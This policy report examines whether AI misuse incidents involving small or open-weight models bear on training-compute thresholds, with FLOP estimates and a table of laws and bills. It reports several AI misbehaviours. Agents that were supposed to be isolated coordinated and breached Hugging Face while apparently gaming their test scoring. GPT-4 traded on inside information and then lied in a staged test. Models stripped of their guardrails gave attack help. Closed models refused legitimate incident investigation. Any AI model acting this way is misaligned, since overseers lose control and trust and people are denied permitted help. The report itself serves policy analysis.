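# AI misuse incidents from small or open models, and whether a law passed in response would keep training-compute thresholds

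## What training-compute thresholds are and why an incident can put them in question

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Above it, the model or its developer is subject to extra duties such as safety testing or incident reporting. Engineers count these operations in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Most American statutes and bills on advanced AI set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and call a general-purpose model above it a frontier model. The European Union uses 10^25.

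People commit a good deal of AI-assisted crime with models far smaller than that. Haotian AI, for example, replaces a caller's face with someone else's during a live video call, and its Chinese-speaking sellers market it to scammers. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes how its reporter obtained a copy and saw his own face on another man in a Microsoft Teams call, while the other man was using a gaming laptop. The software costs $1,998 a year plus $498 for each custom face, according to a translated version of *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), a report by the Vietnamese anti-fraud group Chongluadao. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, tracked more than $4 million to the sellers' wallets from October 2023 on. Tom Cross of the security firm GetReal examined the software's files and found inswapper, a face-swapping model that anyone can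 download from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. One copy there, ezioruan's *inswapper_128.onnx*, is a single 554-megabyte file.

A law that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP puts no duty on anyone in that chain, from the company that trained inswapper to the scammer on the call. The download page doesn't give inswapper's training compute, but a half-gigabyte model that does one job almost certainly used thousands of times less than that. Because it isn't a general-purpose model, it would probably fall outside the usual American definition whatever the compute threshold.

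Losses from AI-enabled fraud are serious enough to prompt legislation. Biometric Update's *Biometric defenses put to the test with faster AI face-swap model* reports a vendor's estimate that a fraudster with an ordinary laptop can prepare a believable live face swap in 15 minutes. It also describes a case in which a face swap and a stolen identity led to the transfer of a $75,000 property. The FBI's complaint centre has recorded 22,364 complaints and about $893 million in losses from schemes that use AI, according to Townhall's *Scammers Can Use Your Loved One's Voice to Extort You for Cash* (2026). That total covers all kinds of AI tools, including commercial websites that clone a voice from a short clip, so downloadable models account for an unknown share of it.

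### Models, weights and the counting of operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through the structure and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer, an image or, in Haotian's case, a new face on each frame of a video. Developers do the main training run once, but inference can happen wherever a copy of the weights exists. A training-compute threshold counts only the computation used in training, although inference for a popular system can use far more in total.

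A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own machine and alter it, and the developer can't recall it. InsightFace, which makes inswapper, told 404 Media that it releases the open version for research only and has no control over what anonymous users do with it. In this section, a small model is one trained with less compute than the threshold under discussion. Models in misuse cases are often both open-weight and small, but an open-weight model can also be large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article republished by the Institute for Law & AI, lists it among the models at or above 10^25 FLOP.

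FLOP measures an amount of computation, but people easily confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. The law-review article compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Multiplying a chip's speed by the time it runs gives the total. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip that data centres use for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations a second.

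The chip counts in the table follow from that figure by division. They assume that every chip runs at its rated speed all year, which doesn't happen in real training runs. The two larger costs are Heim and Koessler's estimates for renting newer chips at an optimistic $1.80 an hour, excluding staff and any computing beyond the main run. The smallest cost is scaled down from their estimates.

| Training compute | A100 chips running for a year | Chip rental (2024 estimate) | Where the figure appears |
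|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 10 | about $70,000 | The 2023 US executive order's line for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 | about $7 million | The EU line; OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly twice as much |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 10,000 | about $70 million | The usual US line, roughly five times GPT-4 |

Each step up in training compute greatly raises the cost and reduces the number of models that reach it. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP by 2017, and more than 200 had done so when the law-review article appeared. At that time its authors knew of none above 10^26, but developers have since trained models above that level.

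There is more than one way to count training compute. A developer first pre-trains a model on a huge general dataset, then improves it with smaller steps such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The EU counts the compute used in all of these steps. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total and because thousands of outsiders may fine-tune the same model, each of whom would otherwise have to measure again. Yet they accept that these later improvements can raise a model's abilities by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model can therefore become much more capable while its official compute count barely rises. This matters particularly for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can keep improving it.

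### Where the idea came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first working example of a training-compute threshold. It required companies developing general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government of their training plans, report how they protected the weights from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk." Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can raise or lower this threshold. California's legislature also passed a bill with a 10^26 threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor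 vetoed it. Later American laws used the same threshold.

Lawmakers chose compute largely because developers can estimate it before training begins. A regulator who wants to examine a dangerous model before its release needs some way to identify it first, and most of the obvious measures come too late, because nobody can test a model's abilities or count its users before it exists. But a developer planning to run thousands of chips for months knows roughly how many operations the training will take, because the budget depends on it. The developer can therefore put precautions in place during training, such as stronger security around the weights.

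Compute is also a single number that a company can easily calculate and a cloud provider can check without seeing the model's design or data. A test score is easier to manipulate, because a developer could lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model less capable, whereas training with less compute and the same methods makes the model worse.

Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its error rate in predicting text it hasn't seen. A lower error rate tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, point out that none of these three links is tight and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk." They therefore want regulators to use thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models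 to examine, and to base decisions about what a developer must fix on tests of the model itself.

The last advantage of a high threshold is that it exempts small developers. A university group or start-up that can't spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run falls below it. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold covers developers with smaller budgets each year unless someone raises it.

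The 2023 order's much lower threshold for biological models is evidence that the people who designed these thresholds did not think every dangerous model was large. The law-review article gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A general threshold set with chatbots in mind would not have covered MegaSyn.

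### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with a model, such as face-swap fraud or a voice clone that begs a father for bail money. Because a person decides to cause the harm, the law can act in several ways. It can punish the fraudster under statutes that predate AI, or forbid an act such as impersonating a police officer by video. It can also target a product and its sellers, but this is difficult. Erin West, a former prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organisation, told 404 Media that a case against a company like Haotian depends on proving that the seller knew its customers were scammers or chose not to look. All of these routes remain open after the harm has happened, and none requires knowing how much compute was used to train the model. Heim and Koessler argue that criminal law and the law of civil damages "should of course not hinge on compute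 thresholds," and that neither should most other rules on AI.

Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user in ways they cannot reliably stop. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, presented a staged test in which GPT-4 engaged in insider trading and then lied about it, though nobody had told it to do either. A real case would likewise lack a person with a criminal purpose whom the law could have deterred. If the harm were very large, damages afterwards would be of little use, and the developer might be unable to pay them. A law against loss of control therefore has to apply to the developer while it still controls the model. The law also needs a trigger that can be measured that early, and training compute is one of the few candidates.

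The division isn't perfectly clean, because existing thresholds also cover some kinds of misuse. The 2023 order listed three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that contains almost the same list. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could ask a court to halt a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer, and only where the damage might pass $1 billion or more than 50 people might be killed or seriously injured. The first two are misuse, at a scale where waiting to prosecute would be a poor plan. A $15,000 phone fraud falls far below that scale, and so does a deepfake of a classmate, however badly it hurts the victim.

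### The question an incident raises

On this account, a fraud committed with inswapper is almost no evidence about whether 10^26 FLOP is a sensible threshold for frontier models. But legislatures often act after a particular event, and members will have that event in mind when they vote. A critic can correctly say that the country's AI safety law did nothing about the case in the news. The reply that the law was for something else is sound, but it may not be very persuasive to someone whose mother has just lost her savings.

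This question could come up soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters gave lawmakers something like a mandate on AI, though its shape is unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for bills on frontier-model safety, but doubts about what can pass while Republicans hold the White House. Much of the public anger in the exit polls concerned data centres as well as AI, so it shouldn't be read as a demand for any one kind of safety rule.

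Compute thresholds already have opponents, for reasons unrelated to fraud. Anthropic's draft bill sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, complained that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Falling chip prices partly support his claim, although the framework behind the draft would also exempt any developer without very large AI revenue or research spending. A bipartisan bill for emergency shutdowns uses money instead of operations, and applies to models that cost $100 million or more to train (James, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, 2026).

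Suppose the incident that pushes Congress to legislate involves a model like inswapper. Members could keep the compute threshold for frontier developers and write a separate rule about impersonation. They could change the threshold by lowering it or by adding a test of revenue or conduct. Or they could drop it, arguing that a safety law that did not cover the harm everyone is talking about must be based on the wrong measure. A drafter needs to know which of these options would address the incident while keeping early oversight of frontier developers, and which Congress would be likely to pass.

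## Identifying the model behind an incident and estimating its training compute

To choose among those options, a drafter has to know what kind of model was behind the harm, and news coverage seldom settles that. A headline may name a brand such as ChatGPT, or only "AI," and neither can be compared with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An investigator has to work out what the AI contributed, find evidence of which model it was, check whether its weights are open and whether someone altered them, and then estimate its training compute. The inquiry can stop at any of these steps. If the AI made no real difference, the case is a poor argument for changing AI law, and if nobody can identify the model, its training compute can't be estimated.

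### What the AI contributed

People who study terrorism call the difference a model makes "uplift". *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) defines it as the margin between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources, such as a web search, and what the model provides. (Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that tests how AI models respond to would-be attackers.) The idea also applies to other harms. In the Haotian scams, the fake face was the deception, so the uplift was large. If a swindler only uses a chatbot to fix an email's grammar, the uplift is probably small, because the victim might well have paid anyway.

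It's also worth confirming that the incident happened. In August 2025 the security firm ESET reported finding PromptLock, which looked like the first ransomware to run on an AI model. It used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype that New York University researchers had built, and nobody had used it in an attack.

Many incidents involve more than one model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, breaks past disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns into separate image, text and audio tasks. A single fraud could use a language model for the emails, a voice model for the phone call and a face-swap model for the video, and the largest of the three might have taken thousands of times more training compute than the smallest. The remaining steps therefore apply to each model separately, starting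 with the one that contributed most to the incident.

### Evidence of which model it was

The best evidence of which model was used is a file that investigators can inspect. Tom Cross could link Haotian to inswapper because he had the software and could look inside it. Investigators can also identify the model that malware calls when the malware's code contains the model's name.

Provider records are about as good, where they exist. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and each user has an account, so the developer can review what the user typed. This is how Anthropic learned in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned the accounts and passed the information on. When someone runs an open-weight model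 on their own computer, as Hadley puts it, there is no account and no logging, and no provider can withdraw access. The evidence may exist only on that computer, which the police might never obtain.

A chat history on a suspect's phone shows which product the person used and when, but it may not identify the model, because a product like ChatGPT runs on several models and its developer replaces them every few months. The fake video or voice recording is usually the weakest evidence of which model was used. Detection software may indicate that a clip is synthetic, but different generation tools produce similar clips, and a compressed recording of a video call loses much of the detail that might distinguish them.

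Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. A legislature that studies court records in 2026 therefore learns mostly about the models of 2024 and 2025.

### Open weights and altered copies

Once the model has been named, it is easy to check whether its weights are public, because a public model will have a download page. It is harder to find out whether the perpetrator used the developer's version or one altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. This is guardrail removal, which many sources call abliteration. In late September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Many of these repositories probably hold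 the same model in different file formats, but "the perpetrator used Llama" could still refer to many different versions.

Tech Against Terrorism measured how much the difference matters in the second edition of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in October 2026. Its researchers tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. They gave the models 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. They scored each model out of 100 for how consistently it refused, giving more weight to more dangerous subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

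CBS News reported that three in five models failed, while The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that all but two gave useful information. Both are right. Of the 134 models, 81 (60 percent) gave a complete answer, another 51 gave a useful but incomplete one, and the remaining two, both from Anthropic, passed.

Open-weight and closed models scored about the same overall, but all 13 copies without guardrails failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, scored 97 as released and about 3 with its guardrails removed. When the researchers said they were terrorists and asked for help, Meta's version refused. The altered version replied that they had "a clever and concerning plan" and answered.

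Altering a model this way adds almost nothing to its training compute. Tech Against Terrorism told CBS that altering a smaller model can take minutes, whereas training one takes weeks or months on a large cluster of chips. The copy that scored 97 and the copy that scored 3 therefore have practically the same training compute. Testing the developer's version also reveals little about what a perpetrator had. It's better to test the altered copy, because removal can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks or change its behaviour in other ways, according to Hadley.

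The benchmark shows only whether a model supplies the requested material. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges in its report that this doesn't establish whether anyone could use the answer. The group also has an interest in the findings, because it wants governments to back benchmarks like its own. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS that the benchmark was useful as one signal among many, but that people shouldn't treat "abliterated" as a synonym for "harmful," because refusals also block legitimate work. A perpetrator may not need an altered copy if they pose as a safety researcher. Across the study, models gave a usable response to a self-declared safety researcher 16.9 percent of the time, compared with just under 2 percent for a self-declared terrorist.

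### Estimating the training compute

Few developers publish a training-compute figure, but for many open-weight language models anyone can work out a decent estimate from two published numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. As the model processes a token in the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the general version, which multiplies the number of connections in the network by the number of training examples and the number of times the developer repeats them. The six-operation shortcut works for dense language models, which use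 every parameter on every token.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) is a good test of the formula. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the inputs are 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

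That figure is about 140 times below the usual American threshold of 10^26 and 14 times below the EU's 10^25. A table in *UberWeb* (2026) gives the same figure but labels the model Llama 3.2, which has no 8B version. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) puts the earlier Llama 3 8B, which has the same size and token count, at 9.46 × 10^23. The difference of about 30 percent doesn't matter here, because either figure would have to be more than 100 times too low for the model to reach the American threshold.

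With 405 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens, the largest Llama 3.1 model comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The usual figure is 3.8 × 10^25, which the formula gives for 15.6 trillion tokens. A second method, which doesn't use the token count, multiplies chip speed by running time, as in the earlier table of A100 chips, and corrects for the share of the rated speed that the developer achieved in practice. Sevilla and colleagues suggest 30 percent for large language models. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for this model. At about 990 trillion operations a second, that is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at full rated speed and 3.3 × 10^25 at 30 percent. The two methods agree to within about 15 percent. Without the correction, the second method would wrongly place the model above 10^26.

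The formula can mislead in several ways, and the mistakes matter most for models near a threshold:

- **Unused parameters.** Some models use only part of the network for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active ones. Only the active ones count, so plugging in the total would overstate its compute about thirtyfold.
- **Size as a stand-in for compute.** Alibaba's Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but it learned from 36 trillion tokens and took slightly more compute, 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP in the *UberWeb* table. Puri defines "low-compute" models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is a limit on size. A dense model of that size with 15 trillion training tokens would come to 2.7 × 10^24.
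- **Long passages.** The formula leaves out part of the work a language model does when it relates each token to the ones before it, and that work grows with the length of the passage. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B the formula gives 3.5 × 10^24, and *Scaling with Collapse* gives 1.29 × 10^25. The larger number probably assumes very long passages throughout training. So the model falls on either side of the EU's line depending on an assumption that outsiders can't easily check.
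- **Distillation.** This means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Scaling with Collapse* lists Google's Gemma 3 12B at 1.34 × 10^24 on its own and at 5.80 × 10^24 with the larger "teacher" model included. A law would have to specify which figure it means.

The chip-hours method is necessary for image models because they apply the same parameters repeatedly to different parts of a picture, so the shortcut would undercount. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022, reported about 150,000 hours on A100 chips for its first version. At the 40 percent utilisation that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for models other than large language models, that is about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Some voice models are far smaller. Puri cites an experiment in which people recognised synthetic speech only about 60 percent of the time. The models that generated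 such clips included MelGAN, which has fewer than 10 million parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Formula (FLOP) | Other estimate (FLOP) | How far below 10^26, using the formula where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | – | – | doesn't apply | about 7 × 10^22, from chip-hours | about 1,500 times |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 320 times |
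| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^23, for Llama 3 8B | about 140 times |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | about 29 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25, from chip-hours | about 2.7 times |

Both methods usually can't be used for closed models, because their developers don't publish parameters or chip-hours. The best alternative is a published estimate. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models, and its *AI scaling* shows that the database was updated in November 2026. The figures for closed models are informed guesses and may have large errors.

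### Fraud, deepfakes and malware

No public account names the software that made the faces or voices in the best-known deepfake fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million, after a video call with fakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The AI's contribution is clear, because the call overcame the employee's doubts. But the software could have been inswapper, another free model or a commercial service, and the loss would look the same in each case.

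More is public about the origins of intimate deepfakes. DeepNude, a 2019 app, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Puri identifies it as a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight image-to-image model, and adds that clones of the original still circulate and contribute to sexual extortion. He gives no compute figure, but a month of training on one A100 chip, a generous assumption for a model of that kind, would total about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of 10^26. A website that sells fake nudes in 2026 has no reason to disclose what model it runs, and it may have replaced the old one with something much larger.

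The clearest identification on record comes from a malware case. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a program that queried a language model while running on an infected computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. The program's code contained the model's name, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba had adapted for programming. An investigator can therefore carry out every step, but the estimate in the table falls on both sides of 10^25 FLOP, ranging from 3.5 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 before counting Alibaba's extra training on code. The program reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so someone other than the attackers was running the model and could have kept records, even though its weights were open.

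The attack agent that the security firm Symantec caught in the summer of 2026 had no fixed model. An agent is a program that lets a model plan and take actions in a series of steps. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their full set of instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes the agent as a tool that looks for AI services other people have left open on the internet and uses them, at their owners' expense, to plan break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

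Such an agent could run on an 8-billion-parameter model on a hobbyist's server one day and on a frontier model through a company's paid account the next. The instructions included passages meant to get commercial models to cooperate, which suggests the operators expected to reach some. But Sysdig, another security company, cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. Most of those servers probably run small models, because most machines can't fit larger ones. The agent's brand name doesn't identify the model either. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who hijacked the company's decoys between March and May 2026, one of whom was running OpenAI's Codex agent on what the operator believed was someone else's model.

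Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so it provides good evidence of what the operators wanted but none about which models the agent used elsewhere or whom it harmed.

### Attacks and plots in which someone consulted a chatbot

In nearly all the fatal cases where a product is named, it is a commercial one. In November 2025 a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) quotes Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a member of the group linked to the plot had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. Which ChatGPT model he used depends on when he asked, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 only that August, and OpenAI doesn't publish training compute for its recent models. It is also unclear how much ChatGPT contributed, since he used YouTube as well.

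Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* mentions a shooter who allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI knew about the user because the conversation had taken place on its own service. According to the paper, OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police, but the company didn't. It also cites attacks in Pirkkala, Finland, and in Florida where the perpetrators may have used AI.

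Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, a count that includes deaths in attacks where someone used AI, whether or not AI caused them. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) also reports a sharp rise. Official records can be vaguer. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) attributes deaths to groups' use of "AI chatbots and language models" without naming a product.

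Researchers disagree about how much the chatbots mattered. GNET, an academic network that studies extremists' use of technology, found no public case in which generative AI had given attackers abilities they would have struggled to get elsewhere. Hadley thinks this looks for the wrong thing, because for someone radicalising alone, many small pieces of help and encouragement over a long conversation can add up even when no single answer was secret. That may be true, but it's hard to test, because the person would have to be compared with someone who never had the conversation. The Delhi case is therefore a weak reason for a particular legal threshold, given the doubts about both how much AI contributed and which model was used.

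Evidence that terrorists use stripped open-weight models is even thinner. In its October report, Tech Against Terrorism found no sign of such use apart from one extremist chatbot. A self-described National Socialist had taken a model without guardrails, given it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a reference to neo-Nazi slogans. The October finding seems to conflict with the July count of more than 30 cases. Most likely, the July count consists largely of cases involving commercial chatbots and the October finding concerns downloadable models, though the wording that CBS News reports is loose enough to leave some doubt.

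### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 involved a frontier developer and no human attacker. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely culprits, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them.

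No person intended the break-in, so it fits the definition of loss of control much better than that of misuse. It's also a good example of identification, because the agents ran on OpenAI's systems, the company had the records, and an outside group could examine them. Naming the source took about a week, whereas the public still doesn't know what software the Arup fraudsters used more than two years after the call. However, OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used to train the models involved. They are probably at or above the usual American threshold, but someone drafting a law would want the company's figure. Even less information was public early on. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported in late July that the FBI had declined to comment and that others were calling for more transparency.

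Investigators at Hugging Face, the victim, first tried advanced closed models, which refused to help because they misclassified the work as an attempted attack. The investigators then switched to Chinese open-weight models, which complied.

### When nobody identifies the model

Nobody seems to keep a count of how often investigators identify the model behind a harmful use of AI. Puri writes that the models are "rarely disclosed," and the cases above support this. Only for Haotian, the original DeepNude and LameHug is the model identified precisely enough to make even a rough compute estimate. The Arup fraud has no named tool, the Delhi attack has a product name without a version, and the Symantec agent could use any model it found. The FBI's count of complaints about AI-related schemes doesn't include model names either.

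All three misuse cases in which the model can be identified involve models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. This doesn't show that small models cause most of the harm, because the unidentified models could be large. Suppose investigators identify the model in 10 of every 100 incidents, and 8 of those 10 models are small. The true share of small models across all 100 incidents could be anywhere from 8 percent, if every unidentified model is large, to 98 percent, if every unidentified model is small. Identifying a few more models wouldn't narrow that range much.

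The identified cases aren't a random sample either. Imagine 100 plotters who each use a commercial chatbot and 100 who each run an open-weight model offline. If investigators find 40 of the chatbot users through logs and phone records but only 5 of the others through seized computers, 40 of the 45 recorded cases will involve commercial chatbots, although the true split is even. Terrorism records probably overrepresent commercial products for this reason. Records of malware and scam software may instead overrepresent open-weight models, since a researcher who gets a copy of the software can look for a model inside it. Researchers can't do this with a deepfake website, which keeps its model on its own servers.

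This also limits what Tech Against Terrorism's "no evidence" finding can prove, because offline use of a model stripped of its safeguards leaves the least trace. The finding is still some evidence that such models are not common in plots. Police seize computers after attacks, and if the models were common, a few should have turned up by now.

In Puri's simulations, most of the campaigns he studied could run on consumer hardware, which is evidence that small models are sufficient for a lot of harm. But the incident record doesn't show how often criminals choose them over a commercial service. If a bill's findings blamed small open models for the Arup fraud, opponents could point out that nobody has shown this. A bill that cited LameHug would be easier to defend, because anyone can check which model the program called.

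## Testing the incident against the triggers in current laws and bills

Once an investigator has a model's name and a compute estimate, they can compare the case with the legal texts. By December 2026, the EU, California, New York and Illinois had laws with compute thresholds. Members of the U.S. Congress had introduced three relevant bills, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft.

Each of these laws and bills has a size filter, which selects models and developers by training compute, money or both, and a harm filter, which selects the kinds of damage that count. A developer that passes the size filter has standing duties, such as publishing a safety plan, even if nothing goes wrong. An incident usually leads to a report or a government order only if it also passes the harm filter.

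| Instrument and status | Compute line | Money test | How the tests combine | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate models below it | None | Compute or designation | "Systemic risk" to health, safety, rights or the EU market; no minimum number |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year, for the stricter duties | And | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind |
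| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 1, 2027) | Over 10^26 | Same as California | And | Virtually the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Over 10^26 | Same as California | And | Virtually the same as California |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (in House committees) | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | And | California's numbers, with a slightly different list |
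| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (in House committee) | None; computing worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million revenue from the technology in the previous year, plus access for third parties | And | Loss of control, with no minimum; or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 (in Senate committee) | Over 10^26 | None | Compute alone | Loss of control, weaponization, threats to infrastructure and others; no minimum |
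| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Reportedly 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Compute, and either money test | To halt a model: over 50 people or $1 billion, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape |

### Texts and status in December 2026

The California, New York and Illinois laws have effectively the same trigger. California's definitions, reprinted by the legal database Counsel Stack, cover a "foundation model", a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois size thresholds are materially identical to those in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three harm definitions as virtually identical.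 New York's law was amended to match; the version its legislature passed in 2025 tested a developer's computing spending instead of its revenue.

Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It has applied since January 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to the software vendor Carahsoft. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

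Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law as of December 2 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act the same day, and it is in the Homeland Security Committee. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a third bill in September 2025. All three bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

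The FRONTIER Act is also changing. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote it with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, published an outline of a new version on November 19. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Under the outline, stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan also wants to expand incident reporting and that Obernolte hasn't signed on. She had not released the new text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the July text is the only version available to test line by line.

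People also confuse the July bill with the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. At a December 1 panel, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year override of state laws. That clause was in the June draft, and the July bill sets no time limit on its override.

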